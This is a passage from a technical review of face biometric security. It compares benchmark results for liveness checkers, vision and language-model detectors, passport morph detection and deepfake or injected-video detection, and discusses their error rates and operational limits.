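They repeated the procedure with each of the four datasets. On test images from the dataset used for training, the adapted CLIP model had a mean ACER of 0.4%. An ACER of 5% could mean that a checker misses 10% of attacks and flags no genuine users, or that it misses no attacks and flags 10% of genuine users.

### NIST's 2023 evaluation

NIST's 2023 test is still a useful baseline because it held BPCER fixed and reported each attack type separately. Ngan and colleagues ran 82 passive software algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 bona fide presentations. The attacks were of nine publicly described types, but NIST did not tell developers which types it would use, so that they could not tune their algorithms to the test. Afterwards it named only the types that several developers' algorithms had detected well, so those still undisclosed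 are mostly the harder ones.

When at most 1% of genuine images could be wrongly flagged as attacks (the BPCER), the best algorithms in the impersonation task missed no silicone masks, ordinary prints or screen images. But for one undisclosed type of attack, the best algorithm missed 13%. If the operator instead limited misses of that type to 1%, the best algorithm flagged 20% of genuine images.

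These best results come from different algorithms. The next table shows the share of attacks that four of the strongest entrants missed at a BPCER of 1%. Where an algorithm was not among the ten best, its miss rate is listed as at least the tenth-best rate.

| Algorithm | Print or screen | Print or screen, zoomed in | Silicone mask | Undisclosed type 1 | Undisclosed type 4 | Undisclosed type 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
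| ID R&D (idrnd-001) | 0% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 42% | 42% |
| STCON (stcon-001) | at least 0.8% | 6% | 0% | 13% | 19% | at least 42% |
| Cyberlink (cyberlink-002) | at least 0.8% | at least 6% | 1% | 18% | 13% | 1.2% |
| Kakao Brain (kakao-001) | 0.1% | 3.1% | at least 6% | 7% | at least 59% | 6% |
| Best of all 82 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 7% | 13% | 1.2% |

No entrant was best at everything, and an operator who installs one algorithm gets only that algorithm's performance. The ID R&D entry, for example, stopped every ordinary photograph but missed 42% of two other types of attack. NIST got better results by adding up the scores of four algorithms.

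The zero miss rates are also uncertain because the test had only 207 images of silicone masks. If these were independent samples, an algorithm with a true miss rate of 1.4% would have about a 5% chance of detecting all of them. Several images of the same mask are not independent, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

In most of the ordinary print and screen images in NIST's test, the edge of the paper or tablet and the subject's hands were in view. NIST also tested images zoomed in so far that neither was in view. Error rates rose for all algorithms on these images, and the tenth-best miss rate went from 0.8% to 6%. An algorithm from Alice Biometrics, which had missed none of the ordinary images, fell out of the top ten, so it must have missed about 6% or more of the zoomed ones.

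The face in a zoomed photograph is still a copy, so the algorithms probably made more errors because they had been relying partly on the surroundings. A hand holding a rectangle is an easy sign to learn, but it is a weak basis for a defence because the attacker controls how much of the view the photograph fills. An operator who asks a vendor for results on prints should also ask whether the edges were visible.

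Evasion was harder to detect, and only 27 of the algorithms had a function for it. The lowest miss rate was 0% for ordinary protective face masks, 5% for silicone masks and 62% for undisclosed type 4. NIST used the same 619 images of type 4 in the impersonation task. Cyberlink's algorithm missed 13% of them in that task and 63% in the evasion task. Developers had evidently built the two functions for different kinds of attack, so a buyer with a watchlist cannot rely on the impersonation figures, which apply to account login.

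For some events, NIST had both a video and a still image. Video helped some algorithms a great deal. With impersonation misses capped at 1%, an algorithm from Kasikorn Labs wrongly flagged 19% of genuine stills but only 2% of genuine videos. Others gained nothing, and Kakao Brain's miss rate rose from 1% on stills to 4% on videos at a BPCER of 1% (the share of genuine images or videos wrongly flagged). The comparison included only 79 impersonation attacks, so that rise amounts to about two more missed attacks.

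### Tests by the Department of Homeland Security

NIST tested algorithms on stored images and left out active checkers and special hardware. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since tested active and passive commercial products at a facility in Maryland. Most of the public detail comes from the trade press and vendors, because DHS replaced the companies' names with codes.

The first of these tests covered 21 systems, 15 of them passive, on three smartphones. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* (PAD stands for presentation attack detection) reports that ID R&D's passive product let no attacks through. It met the BPCER limit of 3% on two Android phones but exceeded it on an iPhone 14. Only one other passive product stopped every attack, and it exceeded the limit on all three phones. The same software can be acceptable on one phone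 and too strict on another, so a bank whose customers use their own phones needs results for several phone models.

DHS followed this with the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which tested 12 passive and 6 active systems. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, these systems did better than software that validates identity documents but far worse than face matchers. Paravision (2026) states that its product was the only passive system to meet all of DHS's thresholds.

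Of the six active systems, only Identy.io's stopped every attack (an APCER of 0%), but it rejected genuine users 6% of the time (its BPCER), above the DHS limit of 5%. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that only two of the six met that limit. Identy.io's system was also the fastest of the six, averaging about 18 seconds per transaction.

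Paravision claims to have outperformed the best active system in security. Identy.io's active system accepted 0% of attacks, which no system can beat, so Paravision must have meant another active system or another measure. Active and passive results are also hard to compare because the active test covered the whole capture process with real users, while the passive test used samples collected beforehand (*Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation*, 2026). Users who misunderstand an instruction can raise an active system's error rate, but they don't affect a passive system that receives a finished picture.

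One company, Aware, entered both groups. Its active system stopped every attack in classes A and B, and its passive system stopped every attack in class C, the test's third class, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. The company does not claim in its announcement that either system stopped every attack in all three classes.

Companies choose whether to reveal their codes, and those with poor results have little reason to, so the named results probably look better than the field as a whole. This may change. Singal (2026) reports in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* that the next round will use tougher datasets and recurring tests, and that DHS plans to publish results by name in the round after that.

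### Unfamiliar cameras and new kinds of attack

An operator's cameras, lighting and attackers will differ from those in the developer's training data. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues measured part of this problem by training each model on one dataset and testing it on the other three. The adapted CLIP model's ACER was 0.4% on the dataset it was trained on and 19.8% on the others. Random guessing would give about 50%.

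The table compares it with other models from the same study. "Frozen" means the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained only a classifier on its output. DeepPixBiS and FLIP-MCL are earlier models designed for attack detection.

| Model | ACER, same dataset | ACER, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPixBiS | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| FLIP-MCL | 0.7% | 22.9% |
| InternViT-6B, frozen | 1.6% | 32.0% |
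| InternViT-6B, adapted | 0.7% | 39.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, frozen | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, adapted | 0.4% | 19.8% |

Low error on familiar data did not predict low error on other data. DeepPixBiS did well on its own dataset but was not much better than guessing on the rest. Adaptation reduced CLIP's error on both familiar and unfamiliar images. For InternViT-6B, a far larger encoder, it reduced error on familiar images but increased it on unfamiliar ones, presumably because the extra training taught the model the peculiarities of one dataset, such as a particular tablet or the lighting in one room.

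Part of the gap may come from the threshold. The researchers set it using development images from the training dataset and left it unchanged. If a new camera lowers all scores, genuine images can fall below the threshold even though they still score higher than attacks. An operator could correct this by resetting the threshold using images from the new camera, but that would not help if the scores of genuine images and attacks had become mixed.

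The study also found no training dataset that was best for every model. One leading encoder had a mean ACER of 3.5% across all four test sets after training on Replay-Attack, the database from the 2013 fusion study, and 21.4% after training on OULU-NPU with its six phones. Another encoder, DINOv3-base, did better after training on OULU-NPU (10.4%) than on Replay-Attack (30.7%).

Encoders with broad general training, called foundation models, have helped only a little. The best of them had an error of 19.8% on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 22.9% for FLIP-MCL. Only 5 of the 30 adapted encoders beat FLIP-MCL on the average over familiar and unfamiliar data. All these models worked on single frames, so they could not use blinking or other movement. A checker that examines whole videos might do better.

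Changing the dataset is also an easier test than changing the kind of attack. All four datasets contain mainly prints and screen replays, so the study cannot show how well a checker trained on photographs would detect a mask. Contest organisers have tried to test this. *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021) describes a 2020 contest in which teams trained on video replays and were tested on prints and masks, but says the unfamiliar attacks were still limited in range and quality. LivDet-Face, a contest that began in 2021, went further and supplied no training data. Entrants could use any training data they had and did not receive the test images.

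The Center for Identification Technology Research (CITeR), Clarkson University and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte organised the 2026 edition. Eleven teams submitted 19 algorithms for images and 11 for videos, which the organisers tested on ten types of attack, including a new kind of 3D mask with make-up in skin tones. Incode, which sells checkers, reports that it won the video category with an ACER of 4.74%. *Mitek's passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a strong result in the image category for Mitek, the company behind ID R&D's checker.

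The best video algorithm in the 2024 contest had an ACER of 4.13%. The 2026 figure is slightly higher, but the attacks differed between the two years, so this does not mean that checkers have become worse. There is no sign of rapid progress either. Incode's result is much better than the adapted CLIP model's 19.8%, possibly because companies can train on large private collections that may well include similar attacks, and because Incode's algorithm had whole videos to work with.

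To help a checker detect unfamiliar attacks, some developers add simulated traces of physical and digital attacks to its training images. The checker then learns a wider range of signs than its real examples contain. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) notes that a method of this kind won an earlier contest for models that detect both physical and digital attacks. However, simulation can only cover traces that the developer has thought of, and a new mask material may leave others.

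### Language models as checkers

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text and answers in words. It is appealing as a checker because it might recognise a photograph of a photograph from general knowledge, without being shown examples of attacks, and its answer might also include an explanation.

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues first tested 16 such models without further training. They gave each model one image at a time and asked it for a score between 0 and 1, with 1 for a real person and 0 for an attack such as a printed photo or screen replay. The best model had a mean ACER of 31.1%, and several were at about 50%, no better than chance. Results also varied greatly between datasets, so testing a model on only one could be misleading. InternVL3-8B, for example, had an ACER of 9.2% on one dataset and 47.3% on another.

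The models tested had published weights and between 2 and 13 billion parameters, so the results do not extend to the much larger commercial models. Two of the four datasets are publicly distributed, so some of the test images may also have been in the models' original training data. This would make the models tested without further training look better than they are.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it writes one. In a second method, the researchers asked for a yes or no and trained a small classifier on the model's internal values for 40 variants of the two words. For InternVL3-8B, this lowered the ACER from 31.3% to 16.2% on the training dataset but raised it from 33.4% to 36.0% on the other datasets. The classifier had learned to interpret the model's answers only for the cameras in the training dataset.

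Training the language model itself worked better. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune InternVL3-8B on 55,534 questions and answers they generated from the OULU-NPU training images, plus 87,636 general questions and answers about faces. The resulting model, PADLLM, had ACERs of 16.2%, 8.3% and 26.6% on the three datasets that supplied none of the attack examples. Its average was 17.0%, compared with 28.5% for the original model.

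That seems better than the adapted CLIP encoder's 19.8%, but the two figures are not directly comparable. PADLLM's thresholds appear to have been set with development images from each test dataset, whereas the encoder had to keep the threshold from its training dataset. On average across all combinations of datasets, the best adapted encoder did slightly better, at 14.9% against PADLLM's 16.3%. It is also much faster. On the same processor, the vision encoder of InternVL3-8B took about 2 milliseconds per image, while the full language model took 515.

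PADLLM's remaining advantage would be its explanations. The researchers suggest it for uses that need a justification in words, such as border control and forensic reports. But they scored only its decisions. They did not check whether its descriptions were correct or whether it invented details, which they list as a limitation.

The training data give further reason to doubt PADLLM's descriptions of attacks. A program generated the questions about attacks from the image labels, and the answers are a word or a letter: yes or no, paper or display, printed photo or video replay. None of the published examples requires the model to point out the moiré, glare or paper edge that reveals an attack. The longer descriptions in its training come from the general collection, which covers features such as age, expression and lighting. PADLLM could therefore flag an image correctly and then describe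 a reflection that is not there. Until someone has checked such descriptions against the images, border officers should not treat them as evidence beyond the score.

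## Detecting blended portraits in identity documents

The checkers in the previous section examine what is in front of the camera. A blended portrait, or morph, enters the system earlier, when someone applies for an identity document. In the usual scenario, a person with no criminal record, whom researchers call the accomplice, applies for a passport with a portrait that blends her face with that of someone the police want, whom they call the criminal. The portrait looks enough like the accomplice that the passport office issues a genuine passport, which the criminal then uses.

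At the border gate, a criminal using a blended portrait passes the liveness check because she is a live person. The matcher also accepts her because the portrait is partly of her face. Neither model tests whether the portrait shows only one person.

Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, call an identity document issued with a blended portrait "fraudulently obtained genuine". They say that nobody knows how common such documents are, because they are hard to count without technical means of detection. Traditional border and immigration work uncovered the known cases. Ngan and Grother's sources include a conference talk on cases in Slovenia and a report on activists who got a photomontage into a passport in 2018.

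More accurate face matchers have not solved the problem of morphs. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing test of morph detectors, also measures the share of morphs that match both contributors when the matcher's threshold allows one false match in 10,000. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports from a May 2026 workshop that leading developers had greatly reduced their matchers' miss rates over seven years but had made little, if any, progress in reducing the matchers' vulnerability to morphs. An operator therefore needs a separate model to examine the document photo.

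### One image or a pair

Single-image detection, one of two ways a model can detect blended portraits, checks only the suspect portrait for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or irregular edges around the irises, nostrils and lips. It suits a passport office that has nothing to compare a new applicant's photo with.

Differential detection compares the suspect portrait with a second photo known to be genuine, typically one that a border gate has just taken. It checks whether the two images differ as expected if the portrait also contained someone else's face. The matcher has already accepted the pair as the same person, and the detector checks whether that match can be trusted. It is the clearest example in face recognition of a model that checks a match rather than an image.

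The international standard for morph testing, ISO/IEC 20059, defines two error rates that correspond to APCER and BPCER. The morphing attack classification error rate (MACER) is the share of morphs that the detector passes as genuine, and the bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER) is the share of genuine images that it flags as morphs. Researchers often summarise the two as the equal error rate, their value at the threshold where they match. That threshold is chosen using the test images, so an operator who has to set one in advance will usually do worse.

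### Looking for traces of blending

Many single-image detectors learn from examples of morphs and do badly on morphs made with other software. In *SRL-MAD*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) tried to avoid this by training a detector only on genuine images, so that it would treat anything unusual as suspicious. Their method turns a portrait into a single score in five steps.

1. A Fourier transform splits the image into repeating patterns, from coarse to fine, and records the strength S of each on a logarithmic scale.
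2. In natural photographs, strength falls as patterns become finer, roughly along a smooth curve. The method fits such a curve to the image, log S ≈ a + b log f, where f is the fineness of the pattern, and subtracts it. The remainder shows where the image departs from its own trend.
3. The method arranges this remainder in concentric rings, each containing patterns of similar fineness that run in different directions. An earlier technique averaged each ring. SRL-MAD learns a weight for each position in the ring, so that a trace which appears in only one direction does not disappear in the average.
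4. It combines the rings into three values, for coarse, medium and fine patterns.
5. A small network compresses the three values into one number. Morphs should receive numbers that lie away from those of genuine images.

The researchers trained the detector on SMDD, a collection of computer-generated faces, leaving out its morphs. They tested it on nine sets of morphs made from two collections of real portraits with several kinds of software. Its average equal error rate was 4.76%. Two other detectors trained only on genuine images averaged 14.27% and 23.58%, and three detectors trained on labelled morphs averaged between 10.29% and 22.48%.

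Error rates varied widely around the average. SRL-MAD made no errors at the equal-error threshold on three of the nine sets, but had an error rate of 16.47% on one and 13.01% on another. The 13.01% was for morphs made with StyleGAN2, the same image generator that produced the training faces. On StyleGAN2 morphs made from the other portrait collection, the error rate was only 1.92%, which is evidence against the explanation that the detector had learned to treat the generator's traces as normal. With misses limited to 5%, it wrongly flagged an average of 9.03% of genuine images, far too many for a passport office to examine by hand.

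SelfMAD++, a detector trained on simulated blending traces, did much better in the same comparison, with an average equal error rate of 1.03%. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to the hints about attacks that the simulation provides. Their explanation is fair, but it also suggests that developers who can simulate such traces should do so.

Detectors can lose as much accuracy when the photographs change as when the blending software does. *R-FLoRA* (Ramachandra, 2026) adapts a large CLIP image encoder with a variant of the low-rank corrections described earlier. A filter measures abrupt changes in brightness, which blending tends to disturb, and these measurements control how strongly the corrections act on each image. Ramachandra trained the detector on one dataset, tuned it on a second and tested it on two others. Its equal error rate was between 4.0% and 7.1% on the first test set, depending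 on the training data, and between 15.3% and 20.2% on the second.

All four datasets contained morphs made with the same seven techniques, so the detector had been trained on examples of every technique in the second test set. Only the people, cameras and conditions in that set were new, yet the detector still made errors. It was the best of the ten detectors compared, but to miss no more than 1% of the morphs in that set, it would have had to flag between 43% and 56% of the genuine portraits.

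### Blending the live photo into the document photo

*Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) presents a differential method that uses morphing as a test. The method starts with a document photo D and a trusted live photo L.

1. Ordinary morphing software blends D and L in equal parts to make a new image, R.
2. A face recognition network converts D, L and R into feature vectors.
3. The method computes the cosine similarity of the document photo and the live photo, s_base = cos(D, L). This is the score that a matcher would use.
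4. It computes the similarity of the live photo and the new blend, s_re = cos(L, R).
5. The detection score is the change, Δs = s_re − s_base. A large increase suggests a morph.

If D and L show the same person, blending them gives another picture of that person, so R resembles the live person about as much as D did. If D is a morph, it also contains a second person's face. Blending in L dilutes that face, so R resembles the live person more than D did.

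Suppose two photos of the same person have vectors 20° apart, and R falls halfway between them. Then s_base is cos 20° = 0.940, s_re is cos 10° = 0.985, and Δs is 0.045. Now suppose the accomplice and the criminal have vectors 90° apart, and their morph lies midway, 45° from each. With the criminal at the gate and R again halfway between the two vectors being compared, s_base is cos 45° = 0.707 and s_re is cos 22.5° = 0.924, so Δs is 0.217. A Δs threshold of 0.1 would separate the two cases.

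The same geometry raises a doubt. If R always fell exactly halfway, s_re would follow from s_base, and

Δs = √((1 + s_base) / 2) − s_base.

If blends lay halfway, Δs would decrease steadily as s_base rises for any pair with a reasonable similarity. Sorting pairs by Δs would then give the same order as sorting them by the matcher's score, so the extra blending would add nothing. Any advantage must come from real blends that do not lie halfway. The baseline to beat is therefore plain similarity, which amounts to giving the matcher a stricter threshold.

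Jin and colleagues made this comparison on two datasets. FRLL-Morphs has 102 genuine pairs and thousands of morph pairs from five kinds of software. FEI Morph Version 2 has 400 genuine pairs and 56,000 morph pairs, half with the accomplice in the live photo and half with the criminal. The team tried three ways of making the new blend. The table gives the equal error rates, averaged over four recognition networks.

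| Score | FRLL, accomplice | FRLL, criminal | FEI, accomplice | FEI, criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity | 0.53% | 0.12% | 15% | 1.7% |
| Δs, blend by facial landmarks (OpenCV) | 0.11% | 0.10% | 12% | 1.2% |
| Δs, blend by diffusion model (MorDIFF) | 0.97% | 0.23% | 11% | 1.1% |
| Δs, blend by StyleGAN2-ADA | 7.9% | 5.8% | 24% | 4.5% |

The landmark blend beat plain similarity in every column, though often only slightly. The diffusion blend helped on FEI but not on FRLL, and StyleGAN2-ADA made every result worse. StyleGAN2-ADA must rebuild each face before blending it, and the rebuilt face may not look quite like the person. The method therefore works only if the blending preserves identity. Much of its accuracy came from the matcher's score alone.

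The very low figures for FRLL are uncertain because it has only 102 genuine pairs, so a single false alarm would raise the rate by about 1 percentage point. A detector that flagged none of them could still have an actual false alarm rate of nearly 3%, which would be a problem at an airport.

On FEI, results depend far more on whether the live photo shows the accomplice or the criminal than on the method used. The criminal contributes either 30% or 50% of each morphed portrait. At 30%, the portrait is mostly the accomplice, so it closely resembles her live photo and the extra blending changes little. If the threshold let only 1% of morphs pass, the version with the diffusion blend would wrongly flag about 2% of genuine pairs when the morphs are compared with the criminal's live photo, but about 80% when they are compared with the accomplice's.

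On a smaller version of FEI, re-morphing had a lower equal error rate than the best earlier method when the live photo showed the criminal (1.0% against 2.3%), but a higher one when it showed the accomplice (9.9% against 7.8%). The earlier figures come from other publications, and Jin and colleagues warn that the test pairs may not have been identical.

### NIST's results on familiar and unfamiliar software

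Researchers who build a detector usually also choose its test data. NIST instead runs developers' software itself and keeps part of its test data secret, including some of the morphing methods. The morphs range from crude ones with visible faults to ones with almost no visible trace of morphing. NIST has published results since 2019 and last updated them on 9 January 2026. It has also added a track for software that tries to recover the original faces from a morph.

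NIST summarised the position in August 2025, when it released its operational guidance.

| Type of detector | Morphing software | Morphs detected, best cases |
|---|---|---|
| Single-image | Familiar from training | Up to 100% |
| Single-image | Unfamiliar | Can fall well below 40% |
| Differential | Open-source and closed-source | 72% to 90% |

The 100% detection rate applies when the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine photos. A passport office cannot know which program an applicant used to blend the portrait, or whether the detector's developer had examples from that program, so the rate is a poor guide to how many blended portraits the office would catch. New programs keep appearing, and NIST recently added two diffusion-based methods to its test.

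Differential detectors are steadier because they depend mostly on whose face is in the portrait, and much less on the traces a particular program leaves. Developers usually build them on face recognition technology, so they may make the same mistakes as the matcher, a question discussed later. According to Biometric Update, one leading differential detector still caught only about 72% of morphs in May 2026, with one false alarm per 100 genuine pairs. The figures for re-morphing are better when the criminal is in the live photo, but they come from two public datasets of digital images and are not a reliable guide to performance at a gate.

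NIST's public ranking compares detectors when they wrongly flag only 0.3% of genuine photos. At this stricter limit, they miss more morphs than they would at 1%.

### Ageing, look-alikes, poor images and retouching

A differential detector checks whether a portrait resembles the live person a little less than it should, but ageing can also reduce the resemblance. Ngan and Grother warn that a gap of a decade or more between two photos can lower the similarity of a genuine pair, as can injury or plastic surgery. In the example with angles, suppose that after ten years an honest traveller's live photo is 40° away from her passport portrait. Then s_base is 0.766 and Δs is 0.174, not far below the morph's 0.217.

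Look-alikes cause the opposite problem. If the accomplice and the criminal are sisters whose vectors are only 60° apart, the morph lies 30° from each and Δs is 0.100. The honest traveller with the old passport would have a larger Δs than the sisters' morph, so any threshold that flagged the morph would also flag the traveller. These numbers are invented, but Jin and colleagues also expect Δs to shrink as the two contributors become more alike. Attackers have good reason to choose look-alikes, since both people must pass for the person in the portrait. Ngan and Grother consider morphs of twins or same-sex siblings even harder for human examiners to detect than morphs of unrelated people of similar age and appearance.

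At the May workshop, NIST's Mei Ngan suggested that morphing might stop being a problem if developers solved "the twins problem". This is plausible because a matcher that could tell twins apart would have to detect very small differences in facial structure, and a portrait containing half of someone else's face should differ from the holder's face by at least as much. But the matcher would also have to match people to photos taken ten years earlier, and no current matcher does both well enough.

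Poor images affect the two types of detector differently. Printing and rescanning a morph, or retouching it, can remove some or all of the traces of blending, so a single-image detector may have nothing to detect. Ramachandra tested one such detector, R-FLoRA, on degraded images without retraining it. Its equal error rate on clean images was 4.0%.

| Change to the test images | Equal error rate |
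|---|---|
| None | 4.0% |
| Light JPEG compression (quality 90) | 3.9% |
| Heavy JPEG compression (quality 30) | 12.8% |
| Slight blur | 8.7% |
| Moderate blur | 22.7% |
| Slight noise (30 dB) | 8.9% |
| Strong noise (10 dB) | 20.5% |

He did not use printed and scanned images, partly because producing good ones in large numbers is slow and expensive, and partly because many countries now accept only digital photos. Jin and colleagues also leave printing and scanning to future work. It is therefore unknown how well either method would work on a scanned passport photo.

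In principle, a differential detector should cope better with a scan because it does not need the traces that scanning destroys. But it depends on two images, so a blurred or badly lit live photo lowers the similarity between them and can make an honest traveller look suspicious. Schlett and Busch (2025) studied this by adding four kinds of artificial defect, including blur, to the trusted live photo. They propose setting the detection threshold for each live photo according to its measured quality. A simpler remedy at a staffed gate is to retake the photo.

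Retouching can also cause false alarms. An honest applicant who smooths her skin or reshapes her jaw in an editing program may leave traces that resemble those of blending, and reshaping her jaw may also make the portrait less similar to a later live photo. A passport office could reasonably refuse a retouched portrait as well as a blended one. The difference matters at a border, because the traveller with the retouched portrait is the rightful holder of her passport.

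### At the passport office and at the border

A passport office can stop a morph before issuing a passport, and it has time to examine the photo. But a first application often comes with only one photo, so the office has to use single-image detection, which is weak against morphs made with unfamiliar software.

When an applicant renews a document, the office can also compare the new portrait with the applicant's earlier ones, using a differential detector, an ordinary matcher or a trained examiner. This helps only if the earlier portraits were genuine. Even then, they will usually show the accomplice, who is harder to tell apart from the morph than the other person blended into it.

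An office with a searchable gallery can also detect morphs with one-to-many identification. When an applicant renews her passport with a genuine photo, the search should return her earlier photos with very high scores. With a morph, those scores should be still high but noticeably lower, and the search may also return photos of the other contributor. In a first application, a genuine photo should match nobody, while a morph may match the other contributor. NIST (2025) describes this method as its own invention and claims that it raises fewer false alarms than conventional morph detectors. Many passport offices already run such searches to find duplicate applications, so they would need little new equipment, though they would have to work out which scores count as reduced.

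When a single-image detector flags a photo, Ngan and Grother advise staff to look for visible faults and to read the data attached to the image file, which sometimes includes the name of the editing program, though a careful attacker will have removed it. Staff should then make whatever comparisons the database allows. If doubt remains, the office can reject the application, keep the papers as evidence and ask the applicant to come to a trusted place for a new photo.

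The passport office can resolve the case by taking its own picture of the applicant and printing that in the passport, even if nobody establishes whether the submitted portrait was a morph. A criminal whose face was blended into the original then can't use the passport, and an honest applicant loses only an afternoon. Border officers have no comparable remedy.

Ngan and Grother regard prevention as one of the most effective defences. If an official takes every passport photo and sends it directly to the issuing office, applicants have no opportunity to submit a morph. A photo booth also works if it protects its images from tampering and has a presentation attack detector to stop someone from holding a morph on a tablet up to the lens. These detectors fail to detect morphs at the gate but are useful at enrolment. However, a country can change only its own procedures, and the passports it has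 already issued remain in use until they expire.

Border control needs a detector for those older passports and for foreign ones. It can also test the portrait better, because the gate takes a live photo of the person using the document. The difference between that photo and the portrait is most visible when the person is the criminal. In the FEI results, this reduced the equal error rate from 11% or 12% to about 1%.

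An automated border gate has only a few seconds to check a traveller, and it cannot ask about an old injury. Ngan and Grother recommend referring flagged travellers to a second inspection, where an officer can look for scars, moles or ear shapes that appear in one image but not the other. If the passport contains fingerprints or iris images, the officer can check those too. They are probably the clearest evidence available at the border, because applicants usually give them in person, which leaves an attacker much less opportunity to falsify them.

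The officer should also take a new, high-quality photo. This photo should match the document photo better than the gate photo does, because it is a better image. The new photo and the gate photo should match each other best, because they show the same person on the same day. If the new photo and the document photo still score far below the usual similarity range for one person, and the passport is much less than ten years old, the document photo may be a morph. If the passport is older, the officer cannot rule out ageing, and the comparison may be inconclusive.

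Officers cannot simply rely on their own judgement either, because they do not know the people in the photos, and a good morph looks to them like an ordinary picture of a stranger. The Norwegian ID Centre trains government staff to detect morphs. A speaker quoted in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* would place "super-recognizers", people with an unusual natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces, at the front of the line.

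The choice of threshold depends on who will handle the alarms. A passport office can set it so that the expected number of false alarms per day matches the number of cases its staff can examine. With 10,000 applications a day, a false alarm rate of 0.3% means staff must investigate about 30 honest applicants. For remote enrolment, where applicants photograph themselves, Ngan and Grother suggest that an operator might accept more false alarms and send everyone flagged to an office, if one is within reach.

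Automated gates could limit the extra rejections caused by morph detection in two ways. One is to make the matcher slightly less strict, but this would let in more ordinary impostors. The matcher would presumably also accept more morphs, which the detector would then have to stop. The other is to skip morph detection for passports from countries where officials take the photo. This seems the better choice, as long as the border authority's information about those countries is correct.

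Ngan has also suggested running a detector in the background at first, without stopping anyone, and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. Such a trial could give some idea of how many morphs are in use. But the travellers would have left by then, so investigators would have to settle each case from stored images and whatever records the issuing country was willing to share.

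## Detecting generated and injected video

Passport offices and border gates can take their own photographs, but a bank that opens accounts online must rely on video from the applicant's phone or laptop. That video may be a deepfake, in which software has generated a face or replaced one person's face with another's. It may also be injected, meaning that it bypassed the camera. Deepfakes and injection need different tests, although people often treat them as one problem because many injected videos are deepfakes. A deepfake detector tests whether the content is synthetic, while a source check tests whether the video came from the expected camera and reached the system unaltered.

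### Four combinations

Suppose someone is trying to get into Anna's account. The table shows what each detector would report if it worked perfectly, with a column for the presentation attack checker.

| Video | Deepfake detector | Source check | Presentation attack checker | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, live in front of her phone | Pass | Pass | Pass | Accept |
| Deepfake of Anna on a screen, in front of a real camera | Flag | Pass | Flag | Reject |
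| Deepfake of Anna, injected | Flag | Flag | Pass | Reject |
| Genuine recording of Anna, injected | Pass | Flag | Pass | Reject |

When an attacker plays a deepfake on a screen, the source check correctly passes the video because the expected camera recorded it, so the best clue is the screen itself. Since 2023, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login and identity products, has included deepfake videos among the attacks that laboratories show to the camera, according to the revision history of its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

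A genuine recording of Anna, perhaps from one of her earlier sessions, shows her own skin, the depth of her head and her natural blinks. Even a perfectly accurate deepfake detector would find nothing false in it. The presentation attack checker would also have been right to pass the same video on the day Anna made it. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) lists replays of genuine recordings as one of three kinds of injected content, alongside deepfakes and adversarial alterations.

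*Virtual camera detection* (2025) distinguishes two forms of injected deepfake. The attacker may prepare the video in advance, or sit in front of a real camera while software swaps in Anna's face and passes the result on. In a live swap, a real camera has recorded a live person, so the source check has to establish that nothing changed the picture afterwards, not only that the device has a working camera.

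A false video can enter in three general places: in the camera feed, inside the device or app, and between the app and the remote service that makes the decision. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometrics Laboratory described them at a conference covered in Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). He said that vendors disagree about how much of this path is their responsibility, and that some consider the data outside their scope once the app has processed it. An operator who combines products from several vendors could therefore leave part of the path unprotected.

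### What deepfake detectors look for

Some signs of a deepfake are visible in a single frame, such as blur around the eyes and mouth, inconsistent lighting or an unexpected resolution. Others are visible only across several frames, such as lip movements that do not match the speech or a face that does not move with the head.

In *Media Intelligence Platform*, Fischinger, Hasenbalg and colleagues (2026) compared 19 published detectors of face swaps and similar manipulations on 1,000 videos, 50 real and 50 fake from each of ten datasets. The best detector had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.928, meaning that a randomly chosen fake had a 92.8% chance of getting a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUC of 1.

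A bank cannot tell from an AUC of 0.928 how many fakes the detector would miss at a tolerable rate of false alarms. For a rough estimate, suppose that the scores of real and fake videos follow two bell curves of equal width. Their centres would then be about 2.07 standard deviations apart. With a threshold that flags 1% of real videos, the detector would miss about 60% of the fakes, and with one that flags 10%, it would miss about 22%. Real scores may not follow such curves. The datasets were also for media forensics in general, whereas a bank can ask for a close, well-lit recording, which might make the task easier.

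The fakes in such datasets may also be unsuitable for testing. Stephanie Schuckers of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte said at the same conference as Allgrove that in most of the benchmark datasets her laboratory examined, the fakes did not match the person they were meant to show. A matcher would have rejected those fakes anyway, so, as with crude masks, error rates that include them can be a poor guide to how well a detector catches fakes that a matcher would accept.

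Her laboratory is now testing face-swapping apps. With one app, every frame matched the target. Another produced a face that looked convincing at a glance but could not follow the person's movements in real time, and none of its frames matched. According to *Biometric data injection attack detection*, a draft international standard, live swaps are likely to contain many detectable defects. An attacker who prepares a video in advance has time to remove them, so a defence that forces the attacker to work live makes deepfakes easier to detect.

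### Random challenges

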